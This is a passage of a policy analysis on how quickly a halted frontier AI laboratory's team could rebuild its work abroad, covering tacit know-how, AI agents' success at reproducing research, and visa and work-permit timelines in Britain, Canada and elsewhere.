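One general argument is that written records never suffice, because a reader has to interpret any instruction, and a guide to interpreting it would itself need interpreting. Collins gives the example of the letter x in algebra. A teacher could explain that x means the same in chalk as in print, and on any day of the week, but however many such rules the teacher added, they would not settle the next case. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Ide quotes, argues more practically that writing complete instructions for every technique would cost too much, so using a technique always takes some judgement and experience.

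This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a skilled reader will fail. Instructions with gaps may be enough for someone who already has most of the skill, and people can fill the gaps by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi count three countries, the Soviet Union, France and China, that developed nuclear weapons without extensive personal contact with an earlier design team. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced TEA laser. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group reported that it had independently replicated the Moscow results. In a secret American exercise, the subject of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, three young physicists with no weapons experience were asked to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources, though only on paper.

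Later builders also know that what they are building is possible. One physicist told Collins that starting a helium–neon laser took so much patience that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did. Britain's nuclear test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could manage such a programme. Because Soviet designers had the American description, they felt able to pursue fewer alternatives in parallel. An AI team that had completed a training run at home would have the same confidence in its method, and would know when a poor result meant something had gone wrong.

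But working without the original builders can be slow. The American nuclear weapons programme took about three years, the Soviet one four, the French five and the Chinese nine. If a halted AI project needed years to rediscover its methods abroad, the move would not have been quick, even if the project eventually succeeded.

### What carries over to software

The laser and sapphire builders struggled with physical details that documents omitted or underplayed, such as the length of a wire. Software has fewer such gaps because a computer follows a program exactly, and a copy normally behaves like the original if the hardware and supporting software match. Developers' version histories also store changes to the code, and their experiment logs can store settings and results, including failures that a scientific paper would leave out.

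Copying a program can pass on knowledge that nobody has noticed. If an odd setting keeps a training run stable, copying the file also copies the setting, whether or not anyone understands it. Collins describes "turnkey" methods, which package a procedure so that users no longer need the original skill. Much software works this way.

The weapons laboratories also put a great deal of knowledge into simulation programs of up to a million lines of code. Full tests were few and expensive, and designers still needed judgement to decide which simulation results to trust. Newcomers learned that judgement by working with senior colleagues. The most similar skill in AI is probably judging which ideas that work in small models will still work in a record-sized training run.

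Software engineers learn from one another in person too. Ide cites a 2026 study in which Emanuel and colleagues examined a large American company that closed offices and later ordered staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. Access to the company's code and records evidently did not fully substitute for those colleagues.

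A team that moves together keeps its skills and has to teach them only to recruits who replace the people who stayed behind. How long that takes depends on which skills are missing. The Glasgow group learned one technique in about three weeks of joint work spread over a year, whereas the weapons designers thought a newcomer needed at least five years to develop useful judgement.

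## How much of an AI laboratory's know-how is unwritten

Much of an AI laboratory's know-how is already in files, because its staff work almost entirely on computers that record what they do. Nobody has measured how much exists only in people's heads. Insiders' accounts suggest that it is mainly judgement about which ideas deserve an expensive test and which warning signs deserve attention. People who left large laboratories without their old code have still trained good models within a year, so losing the files slows a team and lowers the quality of its work but need not stop it.

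### Where the knowledge sits

A laboratory's know-how sits in at least six places, each with typical gaps:

| Place | What it holds | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The training method, data processing and chip-level software | Why the engineers chose this design over others |
| Configuration files | The exact settings of each run | Which settings matter, and which nobody ever varied |
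| Experiment logs | Results, including those of failed ideas | Why an idea failed, and whether it would fail again in a different model |
| Internal messages | Reasons, warnings and disagreements | Whatever people settled by talking |
| Trained models | The combined effect of the data and the method | The recipe that produced them |
| People's heads | Judgement, habits and memories of earlier projects | Most exact numbers |

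A trained model's weights reflect everything its developers did, but nobody can work out the training recipe from them. Another team that has the weights of a strong model can still benefit in part from its developers' choices, without knowing what they were, through distillation. As Vlad Feinberg of Google DeepMind described it on The Peterman Pod, a large "teacher" model passes on statistics about its training data to a "student" model, which then performs better than it would if trained on the data alone.

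### Research taste and the memory of failures

Feinberg contrasts research with ordinary software engineering, where a team can list the parts it needs and build them in order. In research, any step may fail, and each result changes which steps are worth trying next. Before testing an idea, a good researcher estimates how likely it is to work and how long it will take. People in the field call this skill research taste, and Feinberg says it takes a while to learn, for example during a doctorate.

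Good taste in choosing which ideas to test can save weeks of work. Suppose that two of twenty ideas would improve a model and that each takes a week to test. Someone who tests them in random order needs 14 weeks on average to find both, while someone whose first five choices include both needs at most five. Taste saves more when each test takes more time or computing power, so it matters most to a team that is short of chips.

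Taste also matters because a record-sized training run has to work the first time. Feinberg's group develops what he calls recipes, which are rules that give a complete training plan for any amount of computing power. The group pairs each recipe with a second rule that predicts how good the resulting model will be. A laboratory can write down both rules, but it is harder to write down when to distrust them.

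Knowing that something failed is of little use without knowing why. Feinberg once tested pipelining, which divides a network's layers among machines, each passing its results to the next. It did not help with the models of the time, whose speed depended on arithmetic, so he abandoned it. When Google wanted to turn Gemini Flash into a mixture of experts, the main obstacle became communication between chips. Geng Yan, a member of his team, proposed pipelining for the new design, and it helped make the switch practical. A newcomer who had read only "no gain" in a log would have avoided the idea, unaware that the reason for its earlier failure no longer applied.

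Outsiders can learn a good deal of this know-how from public sources. Feinberg expects job applicants to know the main published papers on how models improve with size. He has offered interviews in New York to people who complete a set of exercises, mostly from a public textbook, and the first response arrived within about a week. One of the people now leading his team's work on fast models transferred from Google's search business. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with his published advice on the skills that laboratories want. The basic skills therefore seem to be much the same everywhere, with a smaller amount of know-how particular to each laboratory.

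### Noisy signals and the torch.sum bug

During a training run, staff watch curves of the model's error and judge whether an odd movement matters. One of the people who built GPT-4.5 compared this to "reading tea leaves", according to Deciphr AI. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the same recording, includes an estimate that about half the things that look really bad turn out to be fine. The speaker added that if the share were lower, the team would not be looking closely enough. OpenAI has moved part of this judgement into software that helps staff tell a hardware fault from corrupted data or a mistake in the code.

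The best-documented example of fault-finding at this scale is the PyTorch bug that affected the GPT-4.5 run. It was in the addition function, torch.sum, and the staff found it as follows:

1. They saw several problems with apparently unrelated symptoms. One was a crash that happened only once in every hundred or thousand steps.
2. They could have restarted the job after each crash and carried on. They kept looking because, as a matter of discipline, they did not want an unexplained fault in the run.
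3. Engineers pursued several explanations, and the group voted on which was most likely. The correct one received the fewest votes.
4. Somebody read through the code, looking for paths that a program rarely takes. OpenAI had written most of its chip-level operations itself, but used PyTorch's standard functions where speed hardly mattered. One of these was torch.sum.
5. Certain rare patterns in the data made the function use memory that it should not have touched, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a summary of the recording. Most users of PyTorch probably never met those conditions, but OpenAI's run did.
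6. An engineer fixed the faulty line, and the other problems went away too.

Once the engineers had the answer, anyone could copy it. The habit of chasing a crash that rare is harder to pass on, because new staff first have to see that it is worthwhile. But the vote also shows the limits of experience, since the experts' shared intuition led them to rank the right answer last. It was found by patiently reading the code, which a capable newcomer, or an AI agent with enough time, might have done equally well.

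Companies can put some of this skill into writing. OpenAI has published an account of how its engineers tracked down rare crashes in Rockset, a data system behind many of its internal tools. They began by closely examining a few crash files. Readers can learn from such an account how the engineers searched, which is more useful than the fix alone when they face a different fault.

### What people have rebuilt after leaving

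Yi Tay trained language models at Google before he co-founded the start-up Reka. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, he describes doing the same work without Google's code, chips or support staff. He reports that Reka built everything from scratch and matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 in less than a year.

A large company would normally test a design at several sizes, such as 1, 8, 64 and 300 billion weights, and keep the best options at each stage. Reka could not afford that. It developed its models of 7 and 21 billion weights after very few short trial runs, in which the team changed many things at once and relied on instinct. Tay credits the "strong prior" that he and his colleagues had built up over their careers, which left them fewer options to consider. His account suggests that researchers take their research taste with them when they move.

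Knowledge about running the machines was harder to transfer. At Google, somebody accidentally left a job running for a month, and it trained a model of 20 billion weights without failing. Some of the clusters that Reka rented broke down every few hours, and even saving a copy of the model could take so long that it timed out. Tay suspects that Google's hardware team had shielded him from such trouble. He did not have that team's know-how, so Reka had to write its own monitoring and recovery tools and install its own file system. Tay also had to learn the software that was standard outside Google. He considered using Google's published training code, but it had little support outside the company, and colleagues who had not worked there would have found it hard to use.

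Tay was describing his own company, and GPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model when Reka matched it. Even so, his account is good evidence that a small group can get within a generation of the frontier from memory and public tools. Similarly, one former DeepMind researcher and two from Meta founded the French developer Mistral in April 2023 and released its first model, with only 7 billion weights, that September. In both cases the founders also had money and reputations that attracted staff, so memory does not fully explain their results. Researchers can also bring know-how back. In *Returning to Google DeepMind*, Tay announced that he was rejoining his old manager after a year and a half, having learned a lot about infrastructure outside Google.

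What laboratories will pay for staff is also weak evidence that much of their know-how is unwritten. Feinberg sees "voracious demand" across the frontier laboratories for people who can write fast chip-level code. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The evidence is weak because an employer that pays so much gets the person's talent and reputation as well as what they remember, and takes them away from a rival.

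In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files, and in 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential material before a planned move to OpenAI. Such trade-secret cases probably understate how much know-how leaves in people's heads, because copying a file usually leaves a trace, but an employer can rarely prove what somebody remembers.

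The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the main example of catching up without such people. It recruited mostly from Chinese universities, learned much of what it needed from published work, and had experience from its own earlier models. Its V3 model came out around the same time as Gemini Flash 2.0. Feinberg recalls a newspaper table that placed DeepSeek just behind ChatGPT, though he says it omitted a newer Google model that was far ahead. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. If that is true, some of the know-how reached DeepSeek through a model, without anyone changing employer.

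Researchers have since published more of their methods. The training algorithm Muon, which both Arcee and the developer of Kimi adopted, came out of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which contestants publish their code. A team that left a laboratory today could look up many methods that Reka's founders had to remember or reinvent.

### Rebuilding research from a description

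Experiments in which AI agents try to reproduce papers measure more directly how much a written description leaves out, because the agents have never spoken to the authors. If an agent succeeds, the text and files contained enough information for a reader with its general skill. A failure is harder to interpret, because the description may be incomplete or the agent may have made careless mistakes.

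The simplest test is to rerun a paper's own code. CORE-Bench tests AI agents on this, and its maintainers declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with improved tools than in their own setup, according to *CORE-Bench Hard*. Rebuilding a method without the code is harder. For PaperBench, OpenAI gave agents 20 machine-learning papers without their code, and graders marked each attempt against a detailed list of requirements that the papers' authors had helped write. The best agent in the original 2025 test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, according to Snorkel AI's *PaperBench*. Doctoral-level researchers with 48 hours per paper did better on a subset. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* lists a more recent score of 63.5% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, but does not specify whether that was on the full test or an easier version that marks only the code, so the two figures may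 not be comparable.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, examined how much each kind of file helps. They took 100 papers from a 2025 conference and chose one result from each for agents to reproduce. For one paper, this was an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of test images. They sorted the papers by what the authors had released, and ran four mid-range models once on each:

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
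|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The success rate fell by almost two-thirds between the first group and the last. Missing files probably explain much of the fall, though the groups contain different papers, and some may be harder. The 41% is more surprising, because agents in that group had everything and still failed on most papers. One difficulty was that the researchers' cluster seldom matched the original hardware and software. Many failures also came from poor working habits. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their computing budget.

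People have done better at reproducing papers without the original code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) this way, although the papers and conditions were different. They also found that authors often omit basic facts, and could take the necessary computing time directly from the text for only 20 of the 100 papers.

The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark is closer to the work of a frontier laboratory. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, built 19 tasks from successive records in the NanoGPT Speedrun. In each task the agent received the complete program behind one record and had to match the speed of the next. It could work without help or with hints about what the record-breaker had changed: a sketch of the code, a description in plain language, a miniature paper, or a combination of these.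 The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

(old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If a contestant had cut the time from 200 to 180 seconds, an agent that reached 190 would score 0.5. Zhao and colleagues found that agents built on the leading models of early 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. The hints told them what to change, but they evidently had trouble making the change work inside a program that people had already tuned closely.

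Later systems have gone beyond reproduction. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight attempts, mainly by refining the chip-level code. It was the third AI system to improve the record, though each gain was under 2%. Training on the task also helps. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a model trained to reproduce papers using coding agents as its tools. It has only 27 billion weights, but did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not seen. Falck and colleagues note that replication usually exposes details that the original authors left vague, so the agent has to form and test hypotheses much as in new research.

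*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that almost all published tests of research agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The survey also reports that the top result on MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning contests, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% by February 2026. The success rates in RECLAIM are therefore better treated as a minimum for what agents could do in late 2026.

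All these tests used a tiny fraction of the computing that a frontier run needs. RECLAIM's largest tasks allowed 96 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, an amount of computing that the cluster Meta used for Llama 3 could deliver in about 22 seconds. Agents can guess at a missing detail and try again when an attempt takes so little computing, but a team guessing the data mixture for a run lasting months gets very few attempts.

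### AI as a carrier of know-how

AI could also reduce the amount of unwritten know-how by working out from experts' behaviour what they cannot explain. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's better one, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking as a series of steps. They compared these steps with a three-step method that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors.

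In an online experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics then replied to children's mistakes, some with a guide and some without. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10. People without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those given the experts' own method, drawn from interviews, scored 0.43 points below, and those given GPT-4o's guide scored about the same as the experts.

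The advantage came mostly from tone. The first step in GPT-4o's guide was to acknowledge the child's effort, and tutors' replies scored higher for caring but not significantly higher for usefulness. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, they were about as good overall with a general page of tutoring tips from a college website as with the guide, though less useful. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, could not extract a guide that improved its replies. Cho and colleagues also found that quality was unstable when the model had only one to three conversations to learn from.

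That last result matters for AI laboratories, whose logs hold thousands of small experiments but far fewer record-sized runs. A model might learn from the small experiments how good researchers choose what to test. But a laboratory may have only a handful of examples of an expert deciding whether a method that worked on a small model would work on the largest one, and that judgement would be the most valuable to copy.

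Companies are already writing down unwritten rules so that AI agents can follow them. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) starts from the premise that a general model knows public software well but nothing about one company's private conventions, so senior engineers have to keep correcting it. Yahoo turned such conventions into 87 "skills", packages of instructions that tell an agent what to do, which tools to use and how to check the result. In a survey, 67 engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. Bakal also cites one study in which instruction files cut agents' running time by 28%, and another in which they lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%.

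Engineers who work with AI assistants write down some of their know-how without setting out to, because they have to type in reasons and constraints that a colleague would already know. Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, proposes a system in which employees' assistants share these records with one another, including the reasons for past decisions and lessons from failures. It is a prototype, and nobody has measured its benefit. Sundaresan thinks it can capture only part of one of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge, the relational kind, which people could put into words but usually don't. But it was this kind that most often held up the laser and sapphire groups. Salunkhe and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly have agents run experiments, while the researchers still judge which results to trust. If so, a growing share of the routine work is being written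 down, but the researchers' judgement may still go unrecorded.

A model could carry a laboratory's know-how in its weights if the laboratory trained it on internal code. But in *GPT 4.5*, a discussion of that model, OpenAI staff said their internal codebase was their best test material because it was not public. It is a valid test only if the model has not trained on it. An agent can instead read the code each time it works, but then the know-how stays in the code, and somebody who had only the model would not have it.

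### Leaving with the files or with memory alone

Two hypothetical teams of 50 experienced people resume work abroad on similar clusters. One has the laboratory's code, settings, logs, messages and weights, while the other has only what its members remember and what is public.

Once it had a working cluster, the first team could probably repeat a known run within weeks or a few months. It would still have to adapt the code. OpenAI's chief system architect said that GPT-4.5 could not have run on exactly the same software as GPT-4, and a move to another company's machines may require larger changes. But the team could check its progress against many old runs, and engineers often find faults by comparing a suspicious run with one they trust. AI agents could also search the messages and logs for the reasons behind a setting, which would partly make up for the absence of colleagues who stayed behind.

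The second team would have to rebuild its tools and data before it could start. Reka took less than a year and Arcee about half a year, and neither reached the frontier. AI agents could now speed up the coding, but the data would probably be harder to replace. People may remember that a certain kind of text helped, but not the exact proportions or the thousands of filtering rules. They would also remember the largest mistakes, which would save some expensive training runs. A reasonable guess is six months to a year for a good model somewhat behind the frontier, and longer for one that matches the model the team left behind.

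The first team's advantage would be smaller if both teams were designing a better model than their last one. Old settings and logs become less relevant as the design changes, and both teams would have the same research taste. The first team could still use the old weights to distill new models and run its own agents, while the second would depend on models it could download or rent.

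## Permission to enter and work in another country

A team that could restart a training run within weeks of getting a cluster would still need permission to enter and work in the host country. When an established employer offers a specialist a job, Britain and Canada aim to decide the application within two or three weeks. A developer with no approved employer in Britain would need about 11 weeks at usual processing speeds, plus the time its staff needed to collect documents. A government that wanted the team could speed up most of this process. Many staff at American laboratories are not US citizens, and they may find it harder to get back into the United States later.

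### What visitors and workers may do

A visitor may enter for a limited time and carry out certain business activities, but may not take a local job. A work permit allows a job, usually with one employer that the host state has approved. Some work permits only cover employees whom a company transfers to its own branch in another country. A talent visa is not tied to an employer, so its holder can change jobs or start a company without applying again. This would matter if the new employer closed under pressure from the home state, because staff on ordinary work permits would then have to find another sponsor.

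Britain allows visitors to do a fair amount of technical work. Under *Immigration Rules Appendix Visitor*, an employee of a foreign company may advise, train, solve problems and share skills on a specific internal project with British employees of the same corporate group. Researchers may do research independently or for a project directly related to their job abroad. Visitors may also work remotely for their foreign employer, as long as this is not the main purpose of the visit.

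As a visitor, an engineer from an American laboratory could therefore help colleagues in its London office with a particular problem, but could not take a permanent job there. Someone who resigned to join a new British company would no longer have a foreign employer, so the rules on internal projects and remote work would not apply.

Canada lets some skilled people work briefly without a permit. The Government of Canada's *Global Skills Strategy for workers* allows a person in a management job, or in one that requires a university degree, to work for up to 15 consecutive days every six months or 30 consecutive days every 12 months. Researchers may work for 120 days every 12 months, but only at a publicly funded university or an affiliated institution. The worker must show a border officer evidence such as a contract, and may be paid only if the officer issues a record marked "authorized to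 work". Thirty days is almost as long as Arcee's 33-day training run, and would be enough to help set up a cluster. When the permitted days run out, the person must stop work and apply for a permit from outside Canada.

### Published decision times

The ordinary British work permit is the Skilled Worker visa. Staff transferring within a company use the Senior or Specialist Worker visa. The government's service standards in *Long-term work visas* allow three weeks for a decision on either when the applicant is abroad. Some applicants can pay for a decision the next day or within five working days, according to the guidance page *Work*.

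| Route | Tied to an employer? | Needed first | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Skilled Worker | Yes | A job offer from an approved employer | 3 weeks |
| UK Senior or Specialist Worker | Yes | A post in an approved British branch of the same company | 3 weeks |
| UK Global Talent | No | An endorsement, which takes 5 to 8 weeks, or an eligible prize | 3 weeks |
| Canada, Global Skills Strategy | Yes | Documents from the employer and, for some jobs, a labour market assessment | 2 weeks |
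| EU Blue Card | Yes, at first | A job offer and a degree or comparable experience | Up to 90 days |

Canada's labour market assessment is an official finding that hiring a foreigner will not harm local workers. Many skilled jobs are exempt. For the EU Blue Card, a permit for highly qualified workers, a member state must by law decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application.

Britain's Global Talent visa suits people who do not yet have an employer. *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology* lists artificial intelligence among the eligible fields and sets no minimum salary. An organisation called Tech Nation first assesses whether the applicant is a leader or potential leader in the field. The holder can then work for a company, direct one or be self-employed, and can change jobs without telling the government. The application costs £766 and the healthcare surcharge is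 usually £1,035 a year, so a five-year visa for one person costs about £5,900, which would be a small expense for a frontier researcher or an employer.

Applicants who pay for priority must still wait for an endorsement. According to *Making a priority application for Global Talent*, they should use the faster visa service only after they have been endorsed, so most would wait at least five weeks even with a next-day visa decision. Britain has also widened a separate Global Talent pathway for researchers. In August 2026 the immigration law firm BAL (2026) reported that more than 100 commercial research businesses could now hire through this pathway, which was previously open only to universities and research institutions.

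Other possible hosts have similar visas. The United Arab Emirates' Golden Visa, Saudi Arabia's Premium Residency and Singapore's Overseas Networks & Expertise Pass all let selected specialists change employers. Japan's Highly Skilled Professional visa ties its holder to one organisation at first.

### The delay before work can start

These decision times don't include the time needed for the government to approve the employer. A British company needs a sponsor licence before it can hire a foreigner on a Skilled Worker visa. *Skilled Worker visa* says a licence usually takes around eight weeks and costs £1,682 for a medium or large organisation. The visas would take three more weeks, so a newly founded company would wait about 11 weeks in total.

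A company that paid for priority at both stages might need only three weeks. According to *UK visa sponsorship for employers*, the government offers a licence decision within 10 working days for an extra £750, but accepts only a small number of applications for this service. Officials may also want to visit the business. According to *Pre-licence priority service guidance*, the service excludes several types of licence, including the one for Scale-up Workers, and the company must send its documents within five working days of paying.

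A developer whose British branch is already licensed to sponsor foreign workers could avoid the wait for a licence. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. But the US government could put pressure on such a branch through its American parent. A new, independent company would be less exposed to that pressure but would have to wait for its licence.

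Gathering personal documents adds further delay. Britain's three weeks start only once the applicant has applied, proved their identity and supplied their documents, according to *Apply from outside the UK*. Some applicants need an appointment to give fingerprints, and the nearest centre may be in another country. Canada's two weeks likewise start only after the applicant has submitted a complete application and any required fingerprints. Applicants may need police certificates, a medical examination and certified translations, and they lose the fast service if anything is missing.

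Moving a family requires more paperwork. Under the Canadian scheme, a partner or child can get a decision within two weeks only if they apply at the same time as the worker and meet the same requirements. After arrival, a family may need months to find a home and a school. A single engineer can start work from a hotel, and some parents might go ahead alone, so housing would probably delay the families more than it would delay the training run.

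Visas can also take longer than the published times when applications pile up. Canada's two-week standard lapsed for a time, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault in *Global Skills Strategy once again to deliver faster processing standard*. A minimum team would add very little to a national visa system's workload, but its applications would still wait in the same queue unless officials gave them priority.

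In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was seeking visas to move 20 to 40 of its leading AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver, a group of about the size considered here. Microsoft confirmed that it was opening a laboratory in Vancouver. It already employed the researchers, had offices in both countries and could plan the transfer in advance. A team leaving after a halt order would have less time to prepare.

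### The nationalities of laboratory staff

Citizens of a country need no permit to work there, and citizens of any European Union country can work in all the others. Foreign staff may therefore be able to leave the United States for some destinations faster than their American colleagues. Those destinations vary by nationality. A Canadian, a French and an Indian engineer could each go home at once, but at least two of them would probably need permits to work in the same office.

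Nationality also affects the checks a foreigner faces. Britain requires researchers of many nationalities to get security clearance before working in some sensitive subjects, but exempts Americans, Canadians and EU citizens. Chinese researchers are likely to face more of these checks in countries allied with the United States.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) notes that American laboratories do not publish their staff's nationalities. It cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes people who have since become Americans and people born in the United States who studied elsewhere.

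The 70% estimate may also describe a different group from the people who run large training jobs. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* profiled the top AI researchers in the United States as of September 2022. About 74% held university posts when they published, and most were late in their careers or retired. If the estimate rests on a similar sample, it is a poor guide to the engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

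Industry evidence points the same way, though none of it covers a whole frontier laboratory. According to Lawfare, about 70% of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad. Meta named 11 new researchers when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. Meta picked these researchers individually, so they may not resemble the rest of its staff.

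The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* examined a larger and more recent sample of more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in the field. Across all countries where these researchers worked, 57% had taken their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. Among those working in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree had risen by four percentage points since 2022.

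Most leading researchers at American laboratories were therefore probably born abroad, but the number who still depend on a visa is unknown. Approvals for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, give a partial count. Rahman (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the government approved 219 people for H-1B visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some of them may have left the company or become permanent residents, and the number excludes staff on other visas.

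A foreigner's nationality can also limit what they learn before they leave. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but according to Just Security, no comparable exception exists for Chinese citizens. The employer must keep a foreign employee away from the controlled work while a licence application is pending. A Chinese engineer at an American laboratory might know less about its most sensitive projects than a Canadian in a similar job.

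Before the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, US officials had discussed a broader measure, barring all foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. The industry objected, and an executive order that month did not include the measure. Just Security argues that such a ban would push researchers towards foreign competitors. Combined with a halt order, it would leave foreign staff with even less work to do in the United States and more reason to look for jobs elsewhere.

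### What non-citizens risk by leaving

An H-1B visa depends on a job with the employer that sponsored it. Someone who loses that job currently has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Rahman reported that the Trump administration has proposed ending this grace period. If a halt order led to layoffs, the visa rules could force some foreign staff to leave the United States within weeks, even if the government preferred them to stay.

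Coming back to the United States could be slow and expensive. A federal judge blocked a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B applications, but the government has since proposed another of $103,265. The State Department also reviews applicants' social media and tells them to make their profiles public. Google has warned staff on US visas against foreign travel because of delays at embassies, according to Business Insider.

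A valid visa does not guarantee entry. In April 2026 China's foreign ministry said that American officials at Seattle's airport had questioned and turned back about 20 Chinese scholars with valid visas (Caixin Global, *The Absurd Reality of Rejecting Foreign Scholars at the Border*, 2026). Metz and Tan found that many Chinese researchers were already wary of leaving the United States because they feared they could not return. That fear would discourage a temporary move more than a permanent one.

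People applying for a green card, which gives permanent residence, may have spent years waiting. The wait is especially long for many Indian and Chinese citizens, because the law limits how many employment-based green cards can go to people born in any one country. Applicants who leave the United States without advance permission to travel generally lose an application made inside the country, and taking a job with a foreign company can remove the basis for an employer-sponsored application. Green card holders can lose their permanent residence if they settle abroad, but naturalised citizens can return freely.

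A change in May 2026 may weaken this hold on applicants. McKenzie (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics that the immigration service had announced that people in the country temporarily should be able to complete an application there only in "extraordinary circumstances", and that most would have to apply from their home country. Applicants who have to leave anyway give up less by taking a job abroad.

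A refusal of permanent residence can force a researcher to leave a country quickly, as happened to Kai Chen, a Canadian at OpenAI who had worked on GPT-4.5. On April 25, 2025, she learned that the United States had denied her a green card after she had lived there for 12 years, and that she would soon have to leave, according to Aaj News' *Canadian OpenAI researcher denied US green card, says scientist* (2025). WLS-AM reported that she had gone to Canada, and that she had completed the application before she joined OpenAI. She was to continue her work remotely, according to *Top OpenAI Researcher Denied Green Card, Raising AI Talent Concerns*. OpenAI was free to keep employing her because, as a citizen, she needed no permit to work in Canada, though a colleague without Canadian citizenship would have needed one.

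The American government can also use visas to pressure a company. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 filing that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Such actions might make some staff more cautious and persuade others to leave. Many things besides immigration status would affect whether they accepted an offer abroad.

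### The odds for a whole team

Suppose a team applies for 20 work permits, and each has a 90% chance of arriving within four weeks, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 arrive in time is only about 12% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). On average 18 would arrive, and a project that can start with 15 of its 20 people would have about a 99% chance of being able to do so.

Having spare applicants makes it much more likely that enough permits arrive in time. If the project needs 20 people and 25 apply, the probability that at least 20 get their permits in time is about 97%. The employer would have to find five more people with useful skills who were willing to move.

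But most of the team could arrive and still lack a necessary skill. If four of the 20 are each the only person with a necessary skill, the chance that all four get their permits in time is about 66% (0.9⁴). With two people for each of those skills, the chance of covering every skill rises to about 96%. A team would therefore gain more from a second chip-level engineer than from another person whose work several colleagues could do.

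Assuming independence can also overstate the chance of getting most of the group, because all the permits may depend on the same sponsor licence or government office. Suppose the only risk is a 10% chance that the licence comes late and delays everybody. Each permit still has a 90% chance of arriving in time, but now they all arrive in time or all arrive late. The chance of getting at least 15 people falls from 99% to 90%, while the chance of getting all 20 rises from 12% to 90%. The speed of a move may therefore depend more on the employer's standing with the host government than on the individual applications.

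### What a willing host could waive

Host states set their own decision times, quotas and sponsor rules, and governments have often changed them for people they wanted. Canada created its fast service for skilled workers through ministerial instructions issued on June 12, 2017, according to *Priority processing*, a staff guide from its immigration department (IRCC), and the minister did not need a new act of parliament to do so.

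From July 16, 2023, foreign workers in the United States on H-1B visas could apply for a Canadian work permit that lasted up to three years and let them work for almost any employer. Canada capped applications at 10,000 and reached the cap within two days. Applying did not commit anyone to moving, and some people probably wanted a permit as insurance against losing their American job. Still, the scheme shows that a host country can design a permit for another country's skilled workers and quickly attract thousands of applicants.

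Britain has recently made it easier for foreign companies to become sponsors. *New UK immigration measures*, by the law firm Littler, says ministers promised to fast-track sponsor licences for fast-growing global companies that expand into the country with the support of the Global Talent Taskforce or the Office for Investment. *UK Introduces Visa Refunds and Faster Expansion Visas to Draw Global Talent* (Olage, 2026) reports that the government had introduced faster approvals for overseas firms by June 2026. A relocated AI developer might well qualify, and a quick licence would remove most of the 11-week wait.

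Governments have gone further in emergencies and for national security. In March 2022, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the European Union activated a scheme that gave people fleeing the war a right to live and work in its member states without individual asylum decisions. A 1949 American law allows the government to admit up to 100 people a year as permanent residents for national security or intelligence purposes, even if ordinary immigration law would exclude them. That quota alone would cover the team needed to repeat a training run, by most estimates.

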